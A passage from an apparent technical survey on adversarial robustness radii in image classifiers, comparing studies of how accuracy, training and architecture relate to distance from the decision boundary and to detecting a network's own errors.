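For AlexNet, a 2012 design with an error rate of 43.1%, the formula gives 0.038. For NASNet, a 2017 design with an error rate of 17.3%, it gives 0.011. Each halving of the error rate lowers the result by 0.020.

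The choice of networks does not explain the conflict, because Su and colleagues later tested most of the designs that Rozsa and colleagues had used. Both studies included AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, although Su and colleagues used a revised version of the ResNets.

The attacks differed more. Rozsa and colleagues calculated one direction for each image and moved along it until the label changed. They took the direction from the signs of the gradient (as FGSM does), from the gradient itself, or from a calculation that also raises the score of the most similar other label. If the gradient changes direction along that line, the distance to an error on the line can be much larger than the radius.

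Su and colleagues instead used the Carlini-Wagner attack and a repeated version of FGSM, which recalculate the direction after every step, and searched for the settings that gave the smallest successful change. When they required a particular wrong label, single-step FGSM succeeded on fewer than 3% of images at every step size, while ten smaller steps worked well on every network. If single-direction attacks overshoot more on deep, accurate networks, they could produce Rozsa and colleagues' trend without any difference in the true radii, but neither study tested this.

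The later study does not measure robustness radii directly either. Its main results are for attacks targeting a randomly chosen label out of 1,000, and the nearest wrong label may be much closer. Su and colleagues also divided each L2 distance by the number of pixels, which lowers the result for networks that take larger images. Doubling an image's width and height halves the result for the same average change per pixel. But the L-infinity distances, which they did not adjust in this way, show the same trend.

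The choice of images probably matters less. Rozsa and colleagues used 10,000 training images that all eight networks labelled correctly. Su and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images and, for each network, left out the ones it mislabelled, but they found the same trend on the 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly.

The formula also makes the conflict look stronger than it is. Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of their 18 networks, chosen because no other network was better on both accuracy and distance. In any group chosen this way, distance must fall as accuracy rises, because any network worse than another on both is excluded. Only the steepness and shape of the fall are informative. Networks outside the group need not follow this trend. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was one of the easiest to attack, while AlexNet, with 56.9%, was the most robust of all.

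Su and colleagues found that a network's design affected its robustness more than its size did. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, it took slightly larger L-infinity changes to make the deeper networks misclassify an input, and these networks were generally also more accurate. The two studies may therefore agree about networks of similar design and disagree mainly about comparisons between designs.

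*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) supports a link between accuracy and robustness radius among networks of the same design. It compares networks of different capacities by their mean L2 distance to the decision boundary, measured from 10,000 randomly chosen training images and counting only those a network labels correctly. In each set of networks, both the mean distance and performance on new images rose with capacity.

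The same work found smaller distances on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though CIFAR-10 images have almost four times as many coordinates. It suggests that the CIFAR-10 classes overlap more, so a network needs a more complicated boundary to separate them. This overlap would also make the classes harder to label correctly, so it could lower both accuracy and radii on CIFAR-10 without either causing the other.

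### Twelve MNIST networks

The ImageNet studies relied on attacks and estimates, but Bosman and colleagues measured radii on small networks with a complete verifier. They took 12 fully connected ReLU networks that other researchers had trained on MNIST without adversarial examples. For each network, they kept the images it labelled correctly out of the first 100 in the test set. They then searched for each image's radius among 200 distances, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

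Two checks ran at once to save time, because the result of one can make the other unnecessary. Time limits and memory errors widened the uncertainty in the radius in only 2.6% of cases across training and test images. In the other cases, the measured radius is within one step of the true value.

The table lists the networks in order of accuracy:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Accuracy | Mean radius of valid inputs |
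|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 75.7% | 0.027 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 94.1% | 0.068 |
| 8 | 100 | 95.6% | 0.057 |
| 8 | 200 | 95.6% | 0.067 |
| 2 | 50 | 96.2% | 0.052 |
| 2 | 100 | 96.8% | 0.057 |
| 5 | 100 | 96.8% | 0.063 |
| 5 | 200 | 96.9% | 0.067 |
| 6 | 256 | 97.8% | 0.064 |
| 4 | 256 | 99.0% | 0.067 |
| 2 | 256 | 99.5% | 0.034 |
| 2 | 512 | 99.6% | 0.038 |

The least accurate network has the smallest mean radius, but the two most accurate networks have the next smallest. The second least accurate network has the largest. Spearman's rank correlation between accuracy and mean radius is −0.12, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). This figure is calculated here from the table, as Bosman and colleagues do not report it. Without the least accurate network, the correlation is −0.46. With so few networks, chance could easily produce either value, since a correlation would have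 to be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

Many of the differences in mean radius are also too small to rank the networks reliably. For the networks with means near 0.067, the radii of individual images have a standard deviation of about 0.035, so each mean has a standard error of nearly 0.004. The gap between these networks and the two most accurate ones is much larger than this standard error.

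Two of the networks each have two hidden layers of 256 units but very different accuracies. One is 75.7% accurate with a mean radius of 0.027, and the other is 99.5% accurate with a mean radius of 0.034. A difference of 24 percentage points in accuracy therefore came with only a small difference in radius. Even that difference is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists the less accurate network's mean radius as 0.031.

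The comparison may also understate the gap in mean radius, because the less accurate network's mean covers only the 76 images that it labelled correctly, which are probably easier than average. Images with small radii on one network tend to have small radii on others too, with an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of networks on test images.

Depth may also affect the radius. Among the accurate networks with 256 units per layer, going from two hidden layers to four roughly doubled the mean radius, from 0.034 to 0.067, while accuracy fell slightly. Networks with 100 units per layer showed no clear trend, with mean radii of 0.057, 0.063 and 0.057 for two, five and eight hidden layers. Liu and colleagues had found that certified radii shrank as they added layers of 100 units. Complete verification showed no similar decline, which suggests that at least part of the shrinkage came from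 the looser proofs of their incomplete verifier.

### Changing the training method

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples as well as or instead of ordinary images, can change accuracy and radius separately. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the fully connected designs with FGSM examples, allowing changes of up to 0.2, and with examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), allowing changes of up to 0.3. PGD takes many small gradient steps and moves the result back within the permitted distance from the original image whenever a step exceeds it.

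They also measured two convolutional MNIST designs that other researchers had trained in several ways. The table includes the versions with ordinary training and with PGD:

| Design | Training | Accuracy | Mean radius of valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 256 units | ordinary | 75.7% | 0.031 |
| | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.174 |
| | PGD | 80.2% | 0.268 |
| 3 hidden layers of 1,024 units | ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 |
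| | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.223 |
| | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 |
| Smaller convolutional | ordinary | 98.3% | 0.138 |
| | PGD | 99.0% | 0.159 |
| Larger convolutional | ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 |
| | PGD, changes up to 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 |
| | PGD, changes up to 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 |

A network can mislabel a fifth of ordinary images and still have large radii around the rest. The PGD-trained version of the smaller fully connected design is only 80.2% accurate, yet its mean radius is seven times that of the most accurate of the 12 ordinary networks. PGD training raised both accuracy and mean radius on that design, but on the design with 1,024 units per layer, it raised the mean radius from 0.073 to 0.290 and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 78.2%. FGSM training raised both measures on each design.

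The figures for the convolutional networks are less precise because the verifier often ran out of time or memory. This left average gaps of 0.012 to 0.053 between the largest distance it could prove safe and the smallest at which it found an error. On the larger design, the difference between 0.127 and 0.133 is well within that uncertainty, but the increase to 0.288 exceeds it.

The ordinary convolutional networks still have notably large radii. The smaller one has a mean radius of 0.138, about eight times the mean certified radius of 0.0175 that Liu and colleagues reported for a convolutional MNIST network of similar accuracy. Differences between the networks could explain some of this gap, but the certified radii in the 2020 experiment may also have been far below the true ones.

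### Indirect evidence from CIFAR-10

Verification mostly failed on CIFAR-10, and the convolutional network with 65.0% accuracy was typical. Across three designs with ordinary training, Bosman and colleagues got no result for 19% to 30% of the test images they studied. With adversarial training, they got no result for 47% to 62%. They excluded all these networks from further analysis.

Their attack results still give some information about radii on CIFAR-10. They used PGD to change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, and recorded how many test images each network still labelled correctly. Dividing that figure by ordinary accuracy gives the share of valid inputs that kept their label:

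| Network | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Valid inputs that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ordinary | 54.0% | 11.4% | 21% |
| Convolutional | ordinary | 65.0% | 3.0% | 5% |
| Small residual | ordinary | 74.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Large residual | ordinary | 88.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Fully connected | PGD | 51.0% | 37.6% | 74% |
| Small residual | PGD | 52.0% | 41.5% | 80% |
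| Convolutional | PGD | 59.3% | 47.2% | 80% |
| Large residual | PGD | 71.1% | 56.6% | 80% |

Elsewhere, the paper lists the small residual network's accuracy as 88.4%, which is probably a mistake, since that is the large network's accuracy.

Among the networks with ordinary training, the least accurate kept its label under attack on the largest share of valid inputs. If low accuracy made radii small, we would expect the opposite. But the four networks have very different designs, so the trend may come from depth or layer type. An attack can also miss errors, so the last column is an upper limit on the share of valid inputs with a radius of at least 0.016.

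The networks with PGD training seem to support a link in the other direction, because accuracy under attack rises with ordinary accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, use a simple inequality that explains why this can mislead:

error rate under attack ≤ ordinary error rate + susceptibility

Susceptibility is the share of inputs whose label the attack can change, whether or not that label was correct. A more accurate network can score better under attack just because it starts with fewer errors. In the table, three PGD networks have accuracies ranging from 52.0% to 71.1%, but the share of valid inputs that kept their label is about 80% for each. The more accurate of these networks had more valid inputs, but those inputs were not noticeably more robust.

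### Radii during training

Tracking one network's radii during training avoids differences in design and data, and is the most direct way to test whether a poorly trained network has small radii. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) estimated the distance to the boundary after each epoch, or full pass through the training data. They measured both L2 and L-infinity distances for 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images.

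They estimated the distances with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current image. For a linear classifier, the L2 distance to the boundary between two labels is

gap between the two scores / steepness with which the gap changes

DeepFool calculates this distance for every other label, moves the input to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The formula also shows why training need not increase the distance. Training usually widens the gap between the correct score and the others, but the boundary can still get closer if the scores also become steeper.

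Before training, the boundary was very close to the images, as the theorems about random networks would suggest. The average distance from the images to the boundary jumped after one epoch, then fell as accuracy improved, quickly at first and more slowly later. On Fashion-MNIST, Mickisch and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between accuracy and average distance. The distance kept falling in late epochs, when accuracy was barely changing. They saw the same pattern on MNIST, though the fall was small. They also report it for CIFAR-10, but publish no graphs for that dataset.

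Part of the fall comes from a change in which images count as correct. When training moves the boundary past a misclassified image, that image becomes a valid input, but it is at first very close to the boundary, so it lowers the average radius for valid inputs. Mickisch and colleagues concluded that this did not explain the whole fall, because the radii of correctly classified images were shrinking more generally.

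Their results are also evidence against overfitting and limited network size as explanations. Overfitting should have raised the error rate on test images, but that rate was falling while the distances shrank, and distances did not differ significantly between training and test images. The networks were not too small to have larger radii, since the same designs kept much larger distances when PGD examples replaced half of each training batch. On MNIST, the average distance in those networks even rose slightly over time. However, some of the apparent fall in distance could come from DeepFool finding closer errors on better-trained networks.

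Much longer training may reverse the trend. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks long after test accuracy had levelled off and measured accuracy under PGD attack throughout. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and almost matched ordinary accuracy after 200,000. They call this "delayed robustness".

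A similar rise began after about 10,000 steps in a fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST images. With batches of 200, that is about 2,000 epochs. Mickisch and colleagues published results for only the first 40 epochs, although they report that the same patterns continued with longer training.

Humayun and colleagues explain the rise through the structure of ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and are linear within each one. Late in training, the edges of these regions moved away from the training images and gathered near the boundary between labels. The network's scores then changed more smoothly around each image. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside a network during training, prevented the effect.

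PGD can miss nearby adversarial examples when a network's gradients are uninformative. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, therefore repeated the measurements with AutoAttack, a combination of several stronger attacks. They also saw robustness appear late in training, but they tested much smaller changes, of 0.0025 per pixel on CIFAR-10 compared with at least 0.03 in the earlier work. A change of 0.0025 is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so the result does not confirm that the radii became large.

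Fahradyan and colleagues link the late rise in robustness to a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. They tested a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, on CIFAR-10, and the label survived the attack for 40% of images. Setting the four largest values to zero reduced this to 22% and cut accuracy from 72% to 59%, while zeroing four random values had little effect on either. Robustness and accuracy therefore depended partly on the same values, even though the two had improved at different times.

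These studies suggest that radii grow early in training, shrink as accuracy continues to improve, and may grow again once accuracy stops improving. Only the earliest stage fits the idea that poor training causes small radii. Liu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network, at 73.66% accuracy, was well past that stage. Further training might have made it more accurate, but these results give no reason to expect larger radii as a direct consequence.

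### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Accuracy can conflict with robustness even when a classifier has unlimited training data. Tsipras and colleagues gave a simple mathematical example in 2018, in which an input contains one reliable clue to its label and many faint ones. Su and colleagues cite work of this kind as a possible explanation for their ImageNet results.

Suppose that the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of each input matches the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 10,000 features each equal 0.03 times the label plus standard Gaussian noise. Two simple classifiers use different features:

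| Classifier | Accuracy | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 95% | 1 |
| Sign of the average of the 10,000 faint features | 99.87% | 0.03 |

Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the second classifier makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. But an attacker can change its label by shifting every faint feature by slightly more than 0.03. To change the first classifier's label, the attacker has to move the first feature from 1 to below zero, a distance of just over 1. The first classifier is therefore less accurate than the second, but its robustness radius is more than 30 times as large.

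No cleverer combination of features avoids the conflict. If the attacker shifts each faint feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the faint features look exactly as they would if that label were correct. Only the first feature can then indicate the true label, so the classifier has to follow it over the others. In unaltered data, the first feature contradicts the label behind the faint ones only when it is wrong, which happens for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of those cases. The attack creates the same contradiction in the 95% of inputs whose first feature is correct, so the classifier can be right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

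A shortage of data can create a conflict between accuracy and robustness even when a classifier could have both. Clarysse and colleagues study a linear problem in which the first coordinate determines the label exactly and all the others are noise. The ideal classifier uses only the first coordinate, so it is perfectly accurate and robust to any attack too small to change the true label. Adversarial training that perturbs this coordinate moves the two classes' training examples closer together, which makes the coordinate look less useful. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the trained classifier then relies more on noise.

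In this setting, a larger training perturbation provably increases the error rate, both on unaltered inputs and under attack. The classifier becomes less susceptible to changes in the first coordinate, but the extra errors on unaltered inputs outweigh this gain. Similarly, in experiments on CIFAR-10 with an attack that covers a 2-by-2-pixel patch, adversarial training increased errors under attack when there were few training images and reduced them when there were many.

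## Does higher accuracy make a classifier's own mistakes easier to reject?

A radius test can catch natural errors without large radii, as long as mislabelled images have smaller radii than valid ones. Higher accuracy could help such a test by leaving fewer errors to catch. It could also improve or worsen separability, which is how reliably the radius can be used to distinguish errors from valid inputs. The first effect follows from arithmetic, but the second has to be measured.

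### Fewer errors to catch

Suppose that a classifier has accuracy a, and that a test rejects a share v of its valid inputs and a share e of its natural errors. Then

coverage = a(1 − v) + (1 − a)(1 − e)

accuracy on accepted inputs = a(1 − v) / coverage

Liu and colleagues rejected 3% of valid inputs and 75% of natural errors on their main MNIST network, which is 98.62% accurate. Coverage is therefore 96.0% (0.9862 × 0.97 + 0.0138 × 0.25), and accuracy on the accepted inputs is 99.64% (0.9566 / 0.9601).

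Applying the same rates to a network with 73.66% accuracy, like the main CIFAR-10 network, shows what accuracy does on its own. This second calculation is hypothetical, because the paper lists rejection rates by threshold only for MNIST. For every 10,000 images, the results are:

| | 98.62% accurate | 73.66% accurate (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs accepted | 9,566 | 7,145 |
| Errors accepted | 35 | 659 |
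| Coverage | 96.0% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 99.64% | 91.6% |

Rejection multiplies the number of correct labels per wrong label by (1 − v)/(1 − e), which is 3.88 here, whatever the network's accuracy. The MNIST network goes from 71 correct labels per error to 277, and the hypothetical network from 2.8 to 10.9. For the hypothetical network to also reach 99.64%, the test would have to reject 99% of its errors while rejecting only 3% of valid inputs. The rates come from small samples, but the gap does not depend on their exact values. With the 4% and 80% that Liu and colleagues found on random images, the two accuracies would be 99.71% and 93.1%.

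Rejection still discards fewer correct classifications for each error it catches on the less accurate network. About 90% of the inputs rejected there are misclassified, compared with 26% on the MNIST network.

Even a perfect test could not remove the disadvantage of low accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the highest accuracy that any test can reach on accepted inputs. If a score ranks every valid input above every error, that accuracy is 100% until coverage reaches the network's overall accuracy, a, and a/coverage after that. At 78% coverage, the hypothetical network has accepted all of its valid inputs and some errors, so its limit is 94.4%. The MNIST network could in principle accept 98.62% of images without an error.

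### Why accuracy need not improve separability

A classifier can be accurate even if its confidence scores don't help identify which of its labels are wrong. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time but assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction, so its AUROC is 0.5. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is therefore 1, and an investor can avoid acting on any wrong prediction by ignoring those with a confidence of 0.4.

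Correcting a mistake can even lower the AUROC. Suppose a classifier labels five images. Two are valid, with radii of 0.030 and 0.025, and three are errors, with radii of 0.015, 0.010 and 0.005. Every valid input has a larger radius than every error, so the AUROC is 1. A better classifier has the same five radii but labels the image at 0.010 correctly. Its accuracy is 60% instead of 40%, but its AUROC is 0.83, because the valid input has the larger radius in only five of the six pairings of a valid input with an error.

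Other researchers had used a construction like this to argue that the AUROC rewards inaccurate models. Galil and colleagues reply that a real network's score would probably change along with its label. They also argue that the higher AUROC is a real improvement, since a user of the less accurate classifier can avoid every error. Mickisch and colleagues observed that newly corrected images join the valid inputs with small radii, so training may produce a milder version of the same effect.

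The 2020 measurements show no clear benefit from accuracy either. On the 11 convolutional MNIST networks, the mean certified radius of valid inputs was 2.2 to 4.0 times that of natural errors, and the most accurate network had the lowest ratio. The three CIFAR-10 networks had lower ratios, from 1.6 to 1.9, but they differed from the MNIST networks in both their accuracy and the images they classified. Each mean also comes from only ten images.

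### Estimating the radius from one gradient

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, tested whether the radius can detect natural errors in networks far larger than those Liu and colleagues verified. They estimate the radius instead of proving a bound on it. Like FGSM, their method moves the image along the sign of a single gradient, but it computes that gradient from the network's predicted label, so it doesn't need the true label.

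The more careful version, RR-BS, doubles the step in this direction until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the smallest step that changes it. As with any attack, the result is an upper limit on the true radius, unlike the certified radii from 2020.

A faster version, RR-Fast, replaces the search with a calculation. It takes one trial step of 0.01 and measures how quickly each label's score changes. Let s₀ be the score of the predicted label and r₀ its rate of change, and let sᵢ and rᵢ be the same quantities for another label. If both scores keep changing at the same rate, they meet after a step of

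t = (s₀ − sᵢ) / (rᵢ − r₀)

The estimated radius is the smallest positive t among the other labels. (The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign, which is probably a mistake.) Suppose the trial step lowers the predicted label's score from 6.0 to 5.5 and raises the runner-up's from 4.0 to 4.3. The gap of 2.0 shrinks by 0.8, so at that rate it would close after a step of 0.025.

This rough estimate detected errors almost as well as slower ones. On one CIFAR-10 network, RR-Fast had an AUROC of 0.957 and processed 825 images per second. FAB, a minimal-distance attack, had an AUROC of 0.963 and processed 18 images per second. A single incomplete check on Liu and colleagues' much smaller CIFAR-10 network took 1.7 seconds, although on different hardware.

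### Results on three datasets

The usual score for detecting errors is softmax confidence, which takes almost no extra computation. The softmax function turns a network's outputs into probabilities by raising e to the power of each output and dividing each result by their sum. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its label.

Yan and Weng compared the radius with softmax confidence on networks they had trained to separate errors by radius. Their method, radius-aware training (RAT), adds slightly altered images to ordinary training. If the network labels an image correctly, RAT changes each pixel by up to 0.001 in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. Training on the altered image pushes the boundary away from the original. If the network mislabels the image, RAT changes it in the opposite direction, so a mistake close to the correct region adds little to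 the loss and can stay near the boundary.

The table gives the AUROC for natural errors, using RR-BS for the radius. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, but belong to 100 classes.

| Images | Network | Accuracy with RAT | Radius, with RAT | Softmax, with RAT | Softmax, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 97.60% | 0.9585 | 0.9373 | 0.8980 |
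| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 95.68% | 0.9480 | 0.9412 | 0.9238 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 82.14% | 0.8928 | 0.8935 | 0.8665 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 76.40% | 0.8635 | 0.8693 | 0.8462 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.29% | 0.8465 | 0.8679 | 0.8644 |

The radius did better than the same network's softmax confidence only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it was clearly worse, with an AUROC of 0.8465 against 0.8679, and it was also worse than the softmax confidence of an ordinarily trained network.

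The radius separated errors from correct predictions best on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was also highest. But this comparison changes the dataset as well as the accuracy, as the 2020 experiment did. Images whose correct label is uncertain make some errors unavoidable and can make errors harder to detect, so a dataset with many such images could lower both accuracy and AUROC. Rabanser and Papernot found in controlled experiments that noisy labels and networks with too little capacity can each leave a large gap between the performance of a real test and that of a perfect one.

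Yan and Weng also report what share of valid inputs a test has to reject in order to catch 95% of errors. With these rates, the coverage formula can separate the effect of accuracy from that of separability:

| Accuracy | Valid inputs rejected | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.60% (CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28) | 13.7% | 84% | 99.86% |
| 77.29% (hypothetical, with the CIFAR-10 rates) | 13.7% | 68% | 98.3% |
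| 77.29% (ImageNet, ResNet-50) | 53.1% | 37% | 97.0% |

Lower accuracy alone would reduce coverage from 84% to 68%. The poorer separability on ImageNet reduces it further, to 37%. Using softmax confidence on the same ImageNet network would give 42% coverage.

### Larger radii with the same overlap

Adversarial training can make radii several times larger, but that need not make errors easier to detect. Yan and Weng trained an 18-layer ResNet in three ways and recorded the median radius of its valid inputs and of its errors. Reversed training moves every image towards its correct label instead of away from it. The radii are in units of 0.0001:

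| Training | Median radius, valid inputs | Median radius, errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.8293 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.8249 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.8246 |

Adversarial training multiplied the median radius by 3.7 for valid inputs and by 2.9 for errors, but the AUROC barely changed. The AUROC depends only on the order of the radii. If every radius quadrupled, a threshold four times as high would reject exactly the same images. Yan and Weng attribute the lack of improvement to the training, which treats valid inputs and errors alike, so RAT treats them differently.

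The ratio between the two medians rose from 5.3 to 6.8 with adversarial training, but separability did not improve. Neither medians nor means measure how much the two groups overlap, so the ratios of mean radii from the 2020 networks are only a rough guide to how well a threshold would work.

Adversarial training did help on a second network, a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, where it raised the AUROC of the radius from 0.9261 to 0.9548. Reversed training raised it almost as much, to 0.9503, even though it had made radii smaller on the other network, so larger radii are unlikely to be the cause. The paper doesn't report radii or accuracies for these versions, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. RAT scored 0.9585, but its lead over adversarial training is smaller than the variation between runs.

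### What the radius adds to softmax confidence

The formula for RR-Fast suggests why the radius and softmax confidence often perform similarly. Both depend on the gap between the highest score and the others. The radius also depends on how quickly that gap closes as the image changes, so it can add information only if the gap tends to close faster or slower for errors than for valid inputs with similar scores.

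Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a related idea by making six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or some blur, and recording how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. They prove that changing an image can alter its label only if the gap between the top two scores is at most √2 times the length of the resulting change in the score vector. If the top score leads by 3 and the score vector changes by a length of 2, the label cannot change, because √2 × 2 is about 2.83, which is less than 3.

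Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Stability under the six changes detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

This result may not apply to the radius, which depends on the most damaging small change rather than on six mild ones. Yan and Weng found that the radius lost less of its ability to identify mistakes than other scores did when only predictions with high softmax confidence were considered. Both studies also found an advantage on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh with noise and Yan and Weng with all 15 types of damage they tried. Testing how an image responds to small changes may be most useful where the network's confidence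 is misleading.

### Comparisons across many classifiers

Two networks per dataset are too few to show whether accuracy predicts separability. Galil and colleagues compared 523 existing classifiers on one dataset, ImageNet, using softmax confidence as the score. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03, effectively zero.

Within families of similar networks, the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied:

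| Family | Classifiers | Correlation between accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (a selected group) | 31 | 0.84 |
| VGG | 8 | 0.81 |
| XCiT, with distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

ViT and XCiT are both vision transformers. For XCiT, distillation, which trains a network to copy another network's outputs, reversed the sign of the correlation. The link between accuracy and separability therefore depends on training as well as design. A rank correlation can also be strong when the differences are tiny. Across the eight VGG networks, accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 74.2%, but the AUROC ranged only from 0.862 to 0.868.

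Poor separability can cancel out the benefit of high accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate than ViT-B/32-SAM when both have to label every image. But its accuracy on the images it accepts never exceeds 95%, whatever threshold is set on its softmax confidence. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it accepts fewer than half of the images.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, showed that the fault often lies in the softmax confidence and not in the network. They studied 84 ImageNet classifiers and replaced the confidence without retraining them or changing any labels. Their best method works as follows:

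1. Subtract the average score from every label's score.
2. Divide the results by their p-norm, (Σ|s|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives more weight to the largest scores as p increases.
3. Use the largest result as the confidence, with p chosen on a separate set of labelled images.

This raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-V2-XL from 0.773 to 0.874. It did not help VGG16, a less accurate network whose softmax confidence already scored 0.866. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved considerably. Cattelan and Silva suspect that their softmax confidence was poor because of training techniques such as label smoothing, which teaches a network to give some probability to wrong labels.

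Once they had repaired the scores, the more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting their own errors. The near-zero correlation that Galil and colleagues found may therefore come partly from how modern networks produce confidence scores. But the remaining differences are modest. EfficientNet-V2-XL moved from far behind VGG16 to only 0.008 ahead. Final training also affects how well softmax confidence ranks errors, even when the design is the same. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared two versions of one vision transformer with different final training. Adding a second score, based on the network's internal features, raised the AUROC by 0.42 percentage points for one version and by only 0.08 for the other.

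Cattelan and Silva also report that accuracy almost completely determines how well a repaired classifier performs with rejection. They measure performance by the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. This average falls as accuracy rises, even if the classifier ranks its errors no better. Some researchers correct for this by subtracting the lowest average possible at each accuracy, but Galil and colleagues show that the correction is incomplete. For classifiers whose confidence scores are no better than chance, the corrected figure should be the same at every accuracy, but it is 0.318 at 20% accuracy and 0.178 at 80%. Cattelan and Silva found the same pattern with the AUROC, which avoids this problem.

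The benefit of accuracy may also level off. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied a related task, detecting images that belong to none of the classes a network has learned. It found that detection AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

Within a single dataset, then, a classifier's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well ordinary softmax confidence separates its mistakes from its correct predictions, and a better predictor for repaired scores. None of these large comparisons used the robustness radius. The best within-dataset evidence for the radius comes from Yan and Weng's two pairs of RAT-trained networks. The more accurate network had the higher AUROC in both pairs, by 0.011 on CIFAR-10 and 0.029 on CIFAR-100. But it was a WideResNet-28 both times, so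 its architecture could explain the difference just as well.

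## What can rejection guarantee against an attacker who knows about it?

An attacker who knows about the rejection test can look for adversarial examples that pass it. If the attacker can change the image only by a small enough amount, no such examples exist, whatever the network's accuracy. Distances below are L-infinity unless stated otherwise.

### The guarantee

Suppose that the test accepts an input only if a verifier proves that its robustness radius is at least d. Let x be a valid input, and let x′ be an altered version that the network mislabels and the test accepts. Every point within R(f, x) of x has the correct label, and every point within d of x′ has the wrong one. No point can have both labels, so these two neighbourhoods cannot overlap. Therefore

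‖x′ − x‖ > R(f, x) + d

Without the test, an attacker needs a change only slightly larger than R(f, x). The test adds at least d to that. Two guarantees follow:

- No change of size d or less can turn a valid input into an accepted error, even if the test would have rejected the original.
- If the test accepts the original, then R(f, x) is at least d, so no change of size 2d or less can do so.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove the second result for any two accepted inputs with different labels.

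The derivation doesn't use the network's accuracy or the attacker's method. It also works with an incomplete verifier, because a certified radius is never larger than the true radius.

The guarantee does not cover natural errors, which the test accepts if their certified radii are at least d. A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). An attacker can still cause rejections by moving a valid input towards the boundary until its radius falls below d. Even with exact radii, a valid input is safe from rejection under every change of size d only if its radius is at least 2d.

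### The price on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The test that provides the guarantee also rejects some valid inputs, meaning unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. The false alarm rate v is the share of valid inputs with certified radii below d. A network with accuracy a therefore accepts and correctly labels a share a(1 − v) of unaltered inputs.

On the main MNIST network of Liu and colleagues, a threshold of 0.010 rejects 3% of valid inputs. The network therefore gives an accepted, correct label to about 95.7% of all unaltered images. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and the attacker has to submit an ordinary image file, each pixel can change only in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. The table converts the thresholds into these grey levels, using the rejection rates for the first 100 valid inputs:

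| Threshold d | Valid inputs rejected | Change per pixel covered for every valid input | Change per pixel covered for accepted valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0% | 1 level | 2 levels |
| 0.008 | 2% | 2 levels | 4 levels |
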